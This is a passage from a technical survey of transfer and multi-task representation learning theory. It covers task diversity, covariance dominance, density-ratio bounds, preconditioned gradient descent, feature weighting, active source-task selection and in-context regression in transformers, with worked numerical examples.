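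The opposite mismatch, where target heads are more complex than source heads, causes much less trouble. Engineers often add several layers to a pretrained network when the new task is hard, as when reusing ImageNet features for object detection. Xu and Tewari prove that if the source tasks are diverse over their own class of heads, the features also work for target heads that apply further layers to m functions from that class. Each of the m functions can be computed accurately from φ̂, so their combination can be too. The source error grows by a factor of m times the steepness of the added layers.

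Diversity can require exponentially many source tasks when the source heads are nonlinear. Xu and Tewari consider heads that output zero unless the feature vector lies close to one particular direction, which is a simple use of the ReLU function found in most networks. Such a head gives no information about φ on inputs whose features point elsewhere, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with k. They prove that the number of source tasks needed for diversity grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ, which is about 1,000 for ten features and a million for twenty. With fewer tasks, a wrong representation can have zero error on every source task and still have substantial error on some target. They guarantee an error on that target of one eighth of the largest squared output such a head can have.

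They extend this to other classes of heads through the eluder dimension, a quantity from reinforcement learning. Here it is roughly the number of heads on which two feature vectors must give similar outputs before they are sure to give similar outputs on any other head. If T is below that number, then for some target task and some wrong representation, the target error is at least T/2 times the average source error, so ν is at most 2/T. A loose proof therefore can't fully explain the pessimistic value of 1/T in the index model, at least for sufficiently rich classes of heads. For linear heads the number is only about k. If every head is a combination of a modest number of known curves, a similar number of well-chosen source tasks is enough.

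Xu and Tewari also ran simulations with networks trained using the Adam optimiser. The source task had several outputs, each of which counts as a separate task in the theory. With the total number of source labels fixed at 4,000, spreading them over more outputs reduced the average and variability of the target error. When the source heads were nonlinear, using the learned features worked no better than training on the target alone, and it worked worse when the heads had two or three layers. Both results agree with the theory, although the theory assumes an exact minimiser and Adam may not have found one. Because the simulations used artificial data, they could not show how often real source tasks have this problem.

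### Applying the bounds to real networks

The constants alone prevent the general bound from predicting the error of a real system. In the source stage, Tripuraneni and colleagues multiply the complexities by 4,096·log(n₁T), which is about 57,000 for a million examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is therefore uninformative until the source data include several billion examples for each unit of C(H), even if ν is 1.

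The assumption of an exact minimiser is probably the easiest to relax. If training ends with an average source loss that is η above the minimum, the task-averaged distance grows by at most η, and the target error by at most η/ν. Large networks often reach a training loss close to the minimum, so η may be small, but its effect depends on diversity. With ν = 0.01, η = 0.001 can add 0.1 to the target error. A harder problem is that a large network has many minimisers and the theory treats them all alike, so it can't explain why the one that gradient descent finds might transfer better than the others.

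The proof also requires the true φ to belong to H, because the source stage compares φ̂ with φ. If H contains no representation that suits all tasks, the one that best fits the source tasks may not be the best for the target, even with unlimited source data.

Zhang and colleagues remove some of the other weaknesses for linear heads and squared error. Up to logarithms, their source term for a nonlinear φ is of order (σ²/ν)·[C(H)/(n₁T) + k/n₁], which has no square root and is proportional to the noise variance. They require k + C(H)/T examples per source task, compared with k + kd/T for linear features. They also replace the condition on λ_k. If k is larger than the tasks need, the source heads leave some features unused, so λ_k can be zero and the condition can fail. Their replacement requires only that the target head be a combination of source heads.

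Using these bounds still requires a value for ν, which is hard to measure because its definition involves the unknown true φ and a worst case over all of H, which nobody can search. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio for one given representation instead. The method fits the best linear head to each task, including the target, and divides the average remaining error on the source tasks by the remaining error on the target. They prove that this estimate converges to the correct ratio when the labels have no noise.

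They acknowledge that noise can make the estimate badly misleading. In the ripe-fruit example, label noise of variance 1 raises the remaining error of a representation without colour from 0.01 to about 1.01 on the source tasks and from 1 to about 2 on the target, so the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.01. The source tasks then appear to cover the target fairly well, even though they hardly use colour, which the target needs. The estimate also requires enough target labels to fit a head and measure its error, so it is easier to use for diagnosing a failed transfer than for predicting one.

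## When source and target inputs vary along different directions

Du and colleagues defend the assumption that all tasks share one input distribution with the example of ImageNet, where tasks can use the same photographs and differ only in the category to be recognised. The assumption fails when the target photographs come from a different distribution, for example when the source photographs are nearly grey and the target ones colourful. For linear features, Du and colleagues need only covariance dominance, whose constant c measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs.

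### The worst ratio over all directions

Covariance dominance, Σ_t ⪰ cΣ₀, means that the source variance vᵀΣ_tv is at least c times the target variance vᵀΣ₀v along every unit vector v. The largest possible c is the smallest ratio of source to target variance over all directions and all source tasks. It exceeds 1 if the inputs of every source task vary more than the target inputs in every direction. It is 0 if the target inputs vary in some direction in which a source task's inputs do not, and then the theorem gives no guarantee.

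Comparing variances one feature at a time can miss the worst direction. Suppose shape and colour both have variance 1 in the source and in the target, but their correlation is 0.9 in the source and −0.9 in the target. Along the direction (1, −1)/√2, the source variance is 0.1 and the target variance is 1.9, so c is about 0.05.

Du and colleagues remark that the condition need hold only for a constant fraction of the source tasks. The tasks that satisfy it must then also be diverse among themselves. Suppose half of the source tasks have colourful photographs but use only shape, and the other half use only colour but have nearly grey photographs, in which colour has variance 0.01. Half of the tasks satisfy the condition, and the heads of all the tasks together use both features equally. But leaving out colour raises the average source error by only 0.005, and a target task that depends on colour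 may then fail completely.

### How a small source error becomes a large target error

The source part of the linear bound is proportional to 1/c because a given error in the coefficients can cause up to 1/c times as much prediction error on target inputs as on source inputs. The other part, of order k/n₂, does not depend on c because the learner fits the target head on target inputs.

The table shows the effect of leaving colour out of a representation, for tasks that give colour a weight of 1. Shape has variance 1 throughout.

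| Colour variance, source | Colour variance, target | Added source error | Added target error | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the first row, moving to the target multiplies the error by 100. In the last row, where the target photographs are the grey ones, the move divides the error by 100. The constant c is still 1 in that row because shape has the smallest ratio. A target that varies less than the source therefore does no harm. Extra variation in the source inputs can raise the bound only slightly, through log(κn₁).

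The case in the first row can cancel the whole benefit of transfer. Suppose the inputs in the earlier example (d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100, n₁ = 10,000 and n₂ = 100) have variance 1 in every direction, except that the source variance along colour is 0.01. Then c = 0.01 and κ = 100. Ignoring constants, the source term of the bound rises from 0.092σ² to 13.8σ², which exceeds the rate of 10σ² for learning from the target alone. Reducing the source term to 0.14σ² would take a hundred times as many source tasks.

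This bound is pessimistic when the error is spread over many directions. In a simpler form of transfer, least squares fits one source task with Gaussian inputs, and the target has exactly the same coefficients. If the two covariances have the same eigenvectors, the expected excess risk on the target is σ²/(n₁ − d − 1) times the sum, over all d directions, of the target variance divided by the source variance. When the variances are equal, the sum is 1,000 and the risk is 0.111σ². When the source variance along colour is 0.01 times the target variance, the sum is 1,099 and the risk is 0.122σ², an increase of 10%. Dividing by c would have given 11.1σ².

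The full factor of 100 applies when the error lies entirely in the poorly covered direction. A learner restricted to k features is prone to this error because it keeps the features that most reduce the source error, and colour hardly reduces it.

### The case for covariance dominance

Covariance dominance allows source and target inputs to look very different. Suppose each entry of a source input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the entries of a target input are independent Gaussians with variance 1. A target input will practically never match a source input, but both covariances are the identity, so c = 1. The source tasks may also differ from one another.

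A simple way to keep c from being too small is to draw a fraction p of every source task's inputs from the target's input distribution. Σ_t is then p times Σ₀ plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so c is at least p. If p is 5%, the source term is at most 20 times its value at c = 1, whatever the other 95% of inputs look like. These inputs need labels for the source tasks but not for the target task, so this can be practical when few experts can label the target task.

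Engineers can check the condition in advance on unlabelled inputs, although measuring the variance in every direction takes more than d target inputs. The estimate of c can be too pessimistic, because one badly covered direction determines c even if it contributes little to the actual error.

### Nonlinear features on unfamiliar inputs

The argument for 1/c works because the difference between two linear predictors is itself linear, and its average square depends only on the covariance of the inputs. For nonlinear features, matching covariances guarantee much less. If the source inputs are +1 and −1, x³ equals x, so source data cannot show whether the shared feature is x or x³. The two features differ on Gaussian target inputs with variance 1. If the true feature is x and the learner picks x³, even the best head misses 40% of the target signal.

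Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample in which even the true features have the same covariance in the source and the target. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the plane. Two source tasks draw them uniformly from discs of radius ½ around (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), and the target task draws them from a disc of the same size around (0, 1). The learner has to choose between two representations:

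- **Representation A** gives a point the features (1, 0) if x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ x₁, and (0, 1) otherwise.
- **Representation B** gives a point the features (0, 1) if x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and (1, 0) otherwise.

Representations A and B both split the points in each source disc along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and they agree on the features of each half. Even unlimited source data therefore cannot distinguish them. In the target disc, A separates the left half from the right half, while B gives every point the features (1, 0).

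Suppose A is correct and points with different features have labels from two distributions that do not overlap. If a learner guesses B, its features are constant on the target disc, so no head can tell the disc's two halves apart, however many target examples it is trained on. The learner can therefore predict the right label distribution on at most half of the target inputs. Yet under A, each feature is active half of the time in all three discs. The source tasks cover the feature space perfectly, so comparing the covariances of the true features would give c = 1.

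A linear function that is zero throughout a disc is zero everywhere, but a nonlinear function can be zero on both source discs and large on the target disc. Extending the linear argument would require assuming that, for some c above zero, any two candidate predictors differ on average at least c times as much on source inputs as on target inputs. No such c exists here. The learner cannot check this assumption by comparing covariances, because it involves every representation the learner might choose.

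### When each source task covers only part of the target

Mixing source tasks with different inputs may not help either. Suppose one source task is to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs and another is to do the same in nighttime photographs. A network could learn a feature that is active for cats by day and for dogs at night. The night task's head can reverse the sign of its weight on this feature, so both source tasks have perfect accuracy. A target task with both kinds of photographs needs one head for all of them, and that head will be wrong on either the daytime or the nighttime photographs.

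Agarwal and colleagues use the same ambiguity to prove that transfer can fail in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment. In their experiments, the agent had to find the right actions in a 25-step "combination lock", where high-dimensional observations hide a simple underlying state. They counted the episodes (attempts) the agent needed to solve a target task and averaged the count over five runs.

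| Method | All tasks share the same observations | Each source task has its own observations |
|---|---|---|
| No source tasks | 181,450 | 85,000 |
| Features from ordinary interaction with the source tasks | 8,006 | Did not solve the task |
| Features from cross-sampling | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |

When each source task had its own observations, the target mixed observations from all of them. An agent using features from ordinary interaction could not solve the target within the allowed number of episodes, although an agent without any source tasks could. The underlying dynamics were the same in every task, so differences in the inputs caused this negative transfer.

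Cross-sampling restores the benefit by linking the tasks during training. The learner reaches a state in one source task, then takes the next step from that state in another source task's simulator. Repeating this for all pairs of tasks produces transitions between observations that would otherwise never occur together, so the features have to be consistent across tasks. The method requires simulators that can start from any chosen state. A supervised learner could do something similar by collecting the daytime task's labels for night photographs.

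Agarwal and colleagues prove that ordinary interaction is enough if every source task reaches every raw observation with some minimum probability. They consider this condition too strong for most practical problems, because the minimum probability usually shrinks as the number of possible observations grows.

### Bounds based on density ratios

The supervised counterpart of that condition limits the density ratio, which is the probability density of an input in the target divided by its density in the source. If this ratio never exceeds β, any predictor's average squared error on the target inputs is at most β times its average on the source inputs. This holds for neural networks as well as linear functions, so 1/β can replace c. In the example with three discs, the source density is zero on the target disc, so β is infinite.

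Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, use this ratio in a bound for learning whole label distributions. A conditional mean operator takes any function of the label and returns its expected value for each input. Chemlal and colleagues assume that all tasks share a set of input features and a set of output features, and that each task has a matrix M_t linking the two sets. They prove that the error on a new task, using the best matrix for the learned features, is at most C times the average of the same error over the source tasks, where

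C = β_x·a_x/λ_x + β_y·a_y/λ_y.

The quantities have separate roles:

- β_x and β_y are the largest density ratios, over all source tasks, for the inputs and the outputs.
- λ_x and λ_y measure how strongly the source tasks use their least-used input feature and output feature.
- a_x and a_y are the largest corresponding strengths in the new task.

Unlike the task covariance S, the strengths λ_x and λ_y depend on how much the features vary. λ_y is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of M_tᵀG_tM_t, where G_t is the covariance of the input features in task t. A link between an output feature and colour has weight 0.01 if the photographs are grey and 1 if they are colourful. Tasks that use colour only on grey photographs therefore no longer count as diverse. For λ_x, the weights come from the covariance of the output features instead.

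The density ratios are still needed alongside the weighting. Chemlal and colleagues explain that the source data do not constrain the learned features where there are no source inputs. Because β_x is the largest ratio over all source tasks, the bound also does not apply to the cats and dogs example, in which the source tasks cover the target together but not individually.

This generality has a drawback for high-dimensional inputs, where a small difference between source and target can make the density ratio very large. Suppose source inputs have 1,000 independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation 1, and target inputs have the same form with standard deviation 0.9. Covariance dominance holds with c = 1.23, so the difference is harmless for linear features, but the density ratio at the origin is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶. If the target's standard deviation is greater than 1, the ratio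 has no upper limit. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) notes that density ratios do not exist when source and target inputs have different intrinsic dimensions, for instance when the target inputs all lie on a surface inside the region that the source inputs fill. Mixing target inputs into every source task avoids these problems, because β is at most 1/p when they make up a fraction p of the task's inputs.

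Another remedy is to compare the distributions after the network has reduced each input to a few features. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a three-stage method that learns a representation from labelled source data, estimates the density ratio between target and source features, and then fits a predictor with each source example weighted by that ratio. On six synthetic and real datasets, it had the highest average target accuracy of four variants that differed in which of these components they used. The method assumes that labels depend on inputs in the same way in the source and the target, so it handles changed inputs but not a new head.

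*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) also measures the change in feature space, for networks trained without labels to give similar features to related inputs. The effect of the change on the paper's bound grows at most linearly with the distance between a class's average features in pretraining and in the target.

Measures of shift that compare learned features cannot detect differences that the features omit. If the source stage has left out colour, for example, then grey and colourful photographs of the same object have the same features, so the measured shift between them is zero. Reweighting the source examples afterwards cannot restore the missing feature unless the learner also retrains the representation.

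### Gradient descent when variances are unequal

All these bounds assume that the source stage finds a good fit. In practice, engineers use gradient descent, which can step in the wrong direction when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If a task's coefficients are wrong by e, the gradient of its squared error is proportional to Σ_t e, where Σ_t is the covariance of the task's inputs. Suppose the true shared direction is (1, 0), the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and e is (0.1, 0). The error lies entirely in the shared subspace, but the gradient is proportional to (0.1, 0.05), so a gradient step pushes the learned direction out of that subspace. With isotropic inputs, the gradient would be parallel to e.

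Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, calculate the size of this effect for the first gradient step of a two-layer network. The labels depend on the input along one random direction θ, through a fixed function with a linear part. The step adds a feature along the average of yx (label times input), which with plentiful data is parallel to Σθ, where Σ is the input covariance. In high dimensions, the cosine of the angle between this feature and θ is the mean of the input variances divided by their root mean square, which equals 1 only if all the variances are equal. If one direction in ten has variance 1 and the others have variance 0.01, the cosine is 0.34 and the angle is about 70 degrees, even with unlimited data.

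Further steps can correct the direction, but they may take a long time. In simulations in *Sample-Efficient Linear Representation Learning from Non-IID Non-Isotropic Data* (2023), standard methods performed poorly on linear regression tasks whose inputs were only mildly non-isotropic. A neural-network representation trained in the standard way eventually reached the optimum after a long plateau, but it took almost 100 times as many iterations as the paper's method. Each iteration used 100 new examples per task, so the slower training also used far more data. The plateau was worse with fewer tasks.

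### Why normalising the inputs can damage transfer

Normalising the inputs to variance 1 in every direction makes gradient descent easier, but Zhang, Moniri and colleagues point out that it can destroy the structure the tasks share. In normalised coordinates, the learner recovers Σ_t^(1/2)B instead of B, whereas a target with a different covariance Σ₀ needs Σ₀^(1/2)B.

For example, suppose the only shared feature is the sum of shape and colour. In the source, shape has variance 1 and colour has variance 0.01, so in normalised coordinates the feature is shape plus 0.1 times colour. In the target, both have variance 1, so the feature is still shape plus colour after normalising. The representation learned from the source therefore gives colour a tenth of the weight it should have in the target, and even the best head misses 40% of the signal. This can happen even with ample source data and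 perfect source predictions.

The damage comes from using a different scale for each dataset. If the engineer divides the target inputs by the source standard deviations, colour is ten times larger and the learned feature is again the correct sum. Cai and colleagues similarly undo the rescaling after whitening their task estimates. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network using the statistics of each training batch, can cause the same damage. In experiments by Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, it only mildly reduced the problem of unequal variances and sometimes made generalisation worse. The Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, also helped only mildly.

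### Correcting the gradient instead of the inputs

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance and leaves the inputs unchanged. In the example with correlation 0.5, this turns (0.1, 0.05) back into (0.1, 0), which lies in the shared subspace. The features stay in the original coordinates, so they remain usable on a target with a different covariance.

The method in *Sample-Efficient Linear Representation Learning from Non-IID Non-Isotropic Data* uses this correction and handles source tasks with different input distributions. It also allows inputs that depend on one another, such as successive measurements of a dynamical system. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues add a second correction for heads that use the features unequally. The combination closely resembles KFAC, an existing optimiser that preconditions each layer of a network. They prove that, with a step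 size η between 0 and 1, each step reduces the subspace error to at most 1 − 0.9η times its previous value, plus a term for label noise. The reduction factor does not depend on how unequal the input variances are.

The theorem applies, though, only if the initial subspace error is at most 0.01 divided by the condition numbers of both the input covariance and the matrix of heads. (A condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.) If the input variances range from 0.01 to 1 and the tasks use all features equally, the initial error must be at most 0.0001. That is a thousand times smaller than the error of 0.1 that split averages would give, before constants, in the earlier case of a million isotropic source examples. Each step also needs a new batch of at least order d examples, and more if the noise is large or some direction has little variance. The theorem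 therefore describes the last stage of training and does not explain how a network gets there from random weights.

Preconditioning also cannot make up for information that the inputs lack. The noise term in the theorem is proportional to 1/√v, where v is the smallest variance of the source inputs in any direction. Reducing v from 1 to 0.01 can therefore multiply the noise part of the squared subspace error by 100, which is also the value of 1/c in the example with grey photographs. Preconditioning stops the grey photographs from distorting the features, but learning about colour still requires far more grey photographs or some colourful ones.

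## When the target task needs features that source tasks rarely use

Colourful photographs do not help a learner find the colour feature if the source tasks hardly use it, as in the ripe-fruit example. The harm from such a mismatch between source and target tasks depends on how heavily the target uses each feature compared with the source tasks, and the linear proof leads to a simple measure of this.

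### The ratio of target use to source use

Step 3 of the linear proof divides by λ_k, which measures how much the source tasks use their least-used feature, and multiplies by the largest eigenvalue of the target's task covariance. This assumes the worst case, in which the feature that the target uses most is the one that the source tasks use least. Comparing the two covariances direction by direction gives a sharper bound. Let Q be the average of w₀w₀ᵀ over target heads, just as S is the average of w_t w_tᵀ over source heads. M is again the matrix for which wᵀMw is the signal that the learned features miss on a task with head w.

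1. The average missed signal is the trace of MS on the source tasks and the trace of MQ on the target tasks.
2. Step 2 of the proof shows that the trace of MS is at most E/(0.9c), where E is the average source error.
3. Let ω be the largest eigenvalue of S^(−1/2) Q S^(−1/2). In every direction, the target heads then have at most ω times the average squared weight of the source heads.
4. M has no negative eigenvalues, so the trace of MQ is at most ω times the trace of MS. The average missed signal on the target is therefore at most ωE/(0.9c).

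The quantity 1/c measures the mismatch in inputs as the worst ratio of target to source variance, and ω measures the mismatch in feature use as the worst ratio of target to source use.

Suppose there are two features and S has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The last column of the table gives the source term of the bound for d = 1,000 and 100 source tasks with 10,000 examples each. These values leave out constants and assume that inputs have equal variance in every direction.

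| Target use of the two features | Separate treatment | ω | Source term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 0.018σ² |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.92σ² |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 99 | 99 | 1.8σ² |

Fitting the head on 100 target examples adds an error of about 0.02σ². Uneven source tasks are therefore harmless for targets that are uneven in the same way, because the learner learns poorly only the features those targets hardly use. Swapping the weights makes the source term about 90 times as large as the error from fitting the head.

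The good result in the first row is an average over target tasks, so the learner may still fail on a rare target task that depends on the second feature.

For a single target head w₀, ω equals w₀ᵀS⁻¹w₀. If the source tasks have heads of length 1 and use all k features equally, ω is k for any target head of length 1, which is also the extra factor in the bound for a fixed target. In the ripe-fruit example, ω is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101.

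The largest ratio can overstate the average loss over many targets. The optimal rate for rare directions suggests that the squared error in each feature is roughly inversely proportional to how heavily the source tasks use it. The average target loss is then proportional to the sum of the ratios, trace(QS⁻¹), which is 2 when Q = S and 99 when the weights are swapped. Swapping the weights would therefore multiply the loss by about 50.

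### How weight decay favours the source tasks' features

So far, the representation has had exactly k features, and the target head could weight any of them heavily without penalty. Large networks often have more features than there are target examples, so the head needs another restriction. A common choice is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error.

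In a theorem for linear representations of this kind, Du and colleagues let B have as many columns as there are source tasks. The source stage penalises the squared entries of B and of the heads, and the target stage limits the length of the new head. All tasks must have the same input covariance Σ. Apart from logarithms, the average excess risk is at most of order

σR̄·[√(tr Σ/(n₁T)) + √(‖Σ‖/n₂)] + ρ⁴R̄²·[tr Σ/n₁ + ‖Σ‖/n₂].

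Here ρ describes the tails of the inputs, as before, and R̄ is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of the average of θ_tθ_tᵀ. If the coefficient vectors have length 1, R̄² acts as a soft count of features. It equals k when the tasks use k features equally, but only 1.2 when there are two features with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.01. With 1,000 features, it is still only 17 if one eigenvalue is 0.99 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.01 equally.

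Ridge regression on the target alone has a bound of order σ√(tr Σ/n₂) in this setting. Sharing therefore improves the main part of the bound when R̄² is much smaller than tr Σ/‖Σ‖, which is d for isotropic inputs. The second bracket can be large enough to invalidate this comparison, although Du and colleagues describe it as lower-order. With d = 1,000, n₁ = 10,000, T = 100 and n₂ = 100, it is 0.11R̄² for isotropic inputs with ρ = 1, compared with 0.13σR̄ for the main part. Most of the second bracket comes from tr Σ/n₁, which more source tasks do not reduce.

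The theorem also assumes that the target's coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the average of θ_tθ_tᵀ over the source tasks, so Q = S. Du and colleagues explain the role of the source weighting with a simple case in which the representation multiplies each raw feature by a weight b. To give a feature the coefficient v, the head needs an entry of v/b, which takes up (v/b)² of its permitted squared length. For the same coefficient, a feature with a smaller weight therefore uses more of the permitted squared length.

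With ample source data and a negligible penalty, the source stage makes b proportional to the fourth root of the corresponding eigenvalue. For eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.01, colour gets about a third of the weight of shape, so the same coefficient on colour uses ten times as much of the theorem's limit on squared length. A target that uses only shape, with a coefficient of 1, needs less than a quarter of that limit. A target that uses only colour can have a coefficient of at most 0.66. If its true coefficient is 1 and colour has variance 1, an error of 0.11 remains however many target examples there are. Loosening the limit would remove this error but make the estimate noisier.

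A second theorem extends the result to two-layer ReLU networks, which may have more hidden units than training examples. The bound has the same form, but Σ now describes the outputs of the hidden units. The theorem again assumes that all tasks have the same input distribution and that the target's output weights vary in the same way as those of the source tasks. It gives no guarantee if the target depends on units that the source tasks rarely use.

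### The best weights for a known mix of tasks

Weight decay sets the feature weights as a side effect. *Towards Sample-efficient Overparameterized Meta-learning* (Sun, Narang and colleagues, 2021) derives the best weights for when source and target tasks come from the same distribution. In its target stage, there are more features than examples, so many heads fit the examples exactly, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm. Increasing a feature's weight makes this solution rely more on that feature.

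Their analysis combines the two covariances into one matrix, Σ^(1/2)·A·Σ^(1/2), where A is the average of θθᵀ over tasks. A direction is strong in this matrix only if the inputs vary along it and the tasks use it. In the simplest case the matrix is diagonal and feature i has strength s_i. If the learner keeps all the features, the risk in high dimensions is approximately

[n₂·Σ(1 − p_i)²s_i + (1 + Σp_i²)σ²] / (n₂ − Σp_i²),

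where p_i is the share of the true coefficient on feature i that the fit recovers on average. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n₂, so 40 examples can recover about 40% of the coefficient on each of 100 features, or more on some and less on others. The feature weights determine how the learner divides the total.

In one case, 20 features have strength 1, another 80 have strength 0.1, and the learner has 40 target examples. Without label noise, equal weights recover 40% of every coefficient, leaving an error of 60% of the signal. The best weights recover 81% of each strong coefficient and 30% of each weak one, which reduces the error to 34%. These weights are proportional to the square root of the strength, so a strong feature gets 3.2 times the weight of a weak one. Dropping the weak features entirely leaves an error of 59%, because their signal then acts as noise while the learner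 fits the strong ones. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the formula was already accurate with 40 examples.

In practice, the learner must estimate the strengths from the source data. Sun and colleagues prove that if the learner recovers at least some minimum share of every coefficient, errors in the estimates raise the target risk by at most a multiple of a bound on the estimation error. That bound shrinks as source tasks and total source examples increase. The multiple grows without limit as the minimum share approaches zero, so it is risky to give a feature almost no weight based on a noisy estimate. When source data are limited, however, it can be better to drop the weakest features, because their strengths are the hardest to estimate.

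### When each weighting is best

This protects against errors in estimating the source distribution, but the target may come from a different distribution. The risk formula still applies because it holds for any target strengths once the weights are fixed. The table uses the formula on the same example, with the source weighting chosen for 20 strong and 80 weak features. Each entry is the remaining error as a share of the target's signal, without label noise.

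| Features the target uses | Equal weighting | Source weighting | Best weighting for this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the source | 60% | 34% | 34% |
| Only the 20 strong ones | 60% | 7% | 0% |
| All 100 equally | 60% | 81% | 60% |
| Only the 80 weak ones | 60% | 99.7% | 50% |

Source weighting is best when the target tasks resemble the source tasks and labels are scarce. For a target that uses only the weak features, it is hardly better than always predicting zero. Equal weighting is the safest choice when it is unknown which features the target will use, because its error is the same 60% for every target, and any other weighting has a higher error for at least one.

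Target-aware weighting is never worse than the other two, but it requires knowing which features the target uses. Experts may know this in advance. Otherwise, it has to come from target labels, for instance by holding some back to compare equal and source weighting. The advantage also depends on how many features the target needs. With 40 examples, knowing which 20 features the target uses removes the error, but if the target uses 80, knowing which ones only reduces the error from 60% to 50%.

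The feature weights don't matter when there are more target examples than features and the learner uses unpenalized least squares, because least squares can undo any rescaling of the features as long as no weight is zero. The weights do matter if the learner adds weight decay.

### Choosing source tasks for the target

Changing the weights in the target stage cannot repair a feature that the source stage learned badly. If the source data are not yet fixed, a more direct remedy is to collect more examples of the tasks that use the neglected feature. *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2022) gives a method for identifying these tasks.

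They write the target head as a combination of source heads, w₀ = a₁w₁ + … + a_T w_T, and treat the size of a_t as the relevance of task t. Many combinations usually exist, and they choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. If task t has n_t examples, the source term of the bound is of order

σ²·(kd + kT)·(a₁²/n₁ + … + a_T²/n_T),

apart from logarithms. With equal numbers of examples, this is the earlier bound for a single target, because T times the smallest sum of squares is exactly w₀ᵀS⁻¹w₀. With unequal numbers, the learner can reduce the bound by taking more examples of the tasks with large a_t.

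Suppose 99 source tasks use only shape, while one source task and the target use only colour. The colour source task then has a relevance of 1 and the others have 0. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 examples per source task, the source term is 0.22σ². The theorem requires every source task to have more than d examples, but most of the million examples can still be moved to the colour task. If each shape task gets 2,000 and the colour task gets the remaining 802,000, the source term falls to 0.003σ². Chen and colleagues show that the saving can approach a factor of T if the minimum per task is negligible.

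The relevances are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts by drawing some examples of every task. It uses them to estimate the representation, the heads and the relevances, then draws more examples from the tasks that seem relevant, and repeats this several times. It still draws some examples from tasks that seem less relevant, because an early estimate may have missed the feature that makes one of them useful. For linear representations, Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm's guaranteed rate is never worse than that of equal sampling. In experiments on distorted images of handwritten digits, the algorithm improved on equal sampling with both linear representations and convolutional networks.

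Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a better rule in *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso*. The original algorithm makes n_t proportional to a_t², but for a given combination the bound is smallest when n_t is proportional to |a_t|. The best combination then has the smallest sum of |a_t|, and it needs at most k source tasks. Using few tasks also helps when each one is slow to set up, as in robotics, where a test environment can take weeks. If T is at least of order k², the new rule improves on both the old one and equal sampling by a factor of order T/k² in the worst case.

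The measured gains were much smaller. On the distorted digits, the new rule raised average accuracy by 0.54% over the old rule's 92.6%. When the experimenters took most of the data from at most ten tasks, the new rule improved on equal sampling's 94.3% by 2.2%. Digit tasks probably share most of their useful features, which leaves few that are rare enough for the choice of tasks to matter much.

Active selection suits a single known target. For a range of targets and a fixed total of source feature use, the estimated loss trace(QS⁻¹) is smallest when the source tasks use each feature in proportion to the square root of the targets' use. If the targets use two features in proportions 0.99 and 0.01, the best source proportions are about 0.91 and 0.09, which give an estimated loss of 1.2. Copying the targets' proportions gives 2, and so does using both features equally. Equal use of k features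 gives k for every mix of targets with heads of length 1, so its estimated loss is no higher than that of copying the expected mix, and it is much safer if the expectation is wrong.

### Regression tasks in a transformer's prompt

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers often study it with linear regression, where each prompt contains inputs and labels from one task and the network has to predict the label of a new input. The pretraining tasks correspond to source tasks, and the examples in a test prompt correspond to the n₂ target examples. The network has no separate stage for choosing feature weights, so any preference for some directions over others has to come from pretraining.

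In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the exact high-dimensional error of a simplified transformer with linear attention. Part of this error is the trace of the product of the test tasks' covariance and a matrix that depends on pretraining. With enough pretraining prompts, this matrix penalises a direction more heavily the less the pretraining tasks use it. The inverse of the pretraining covariance also penalises rarely used directions more heavily, but the exact matrix depends on noise and the limited numbers of tasks and examples as well.

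They then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on 20-dimensional regression, with 40 examples per prompt, and tested it on many mixes of tasks. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors, compared with 0.96 for the simple measure trace(QS⁻¹) and 0.39 for a standard measure of matrix similarity. The ratio of target to source use therefore predicts errors well even in a network very different from the linear model, at least on artificial regression tasks.

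In the simplified model, the error on well-aligned test tasks fell as the number of distinct pretraining tasks grew, but the error on poorly aligned ones could rise. This is probably because the model learns more accurately from additional tasks which directions are usually unimportant, and so discounts them more strongly.

Pretraining on the test distribution was not always best either. In one calculation with 100 dimensions, the test tasks used direction i in proportion to i^(−0.9). When there were few distinct pretraining tasks, the error was lower if those tasks concentrated even more on the leading directions. Too much concentration raised the error, and the advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew. Under the square-root rule above, the pretraining mix should instead be flatter than the target's. But that rule concerns only how accurately a learner can find the features, whereas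 the transformer also has to learn how much weight to give a short prompt. With few tasks, it may do better to learn this well for a few directions.

### Pretraining on unusual tasks

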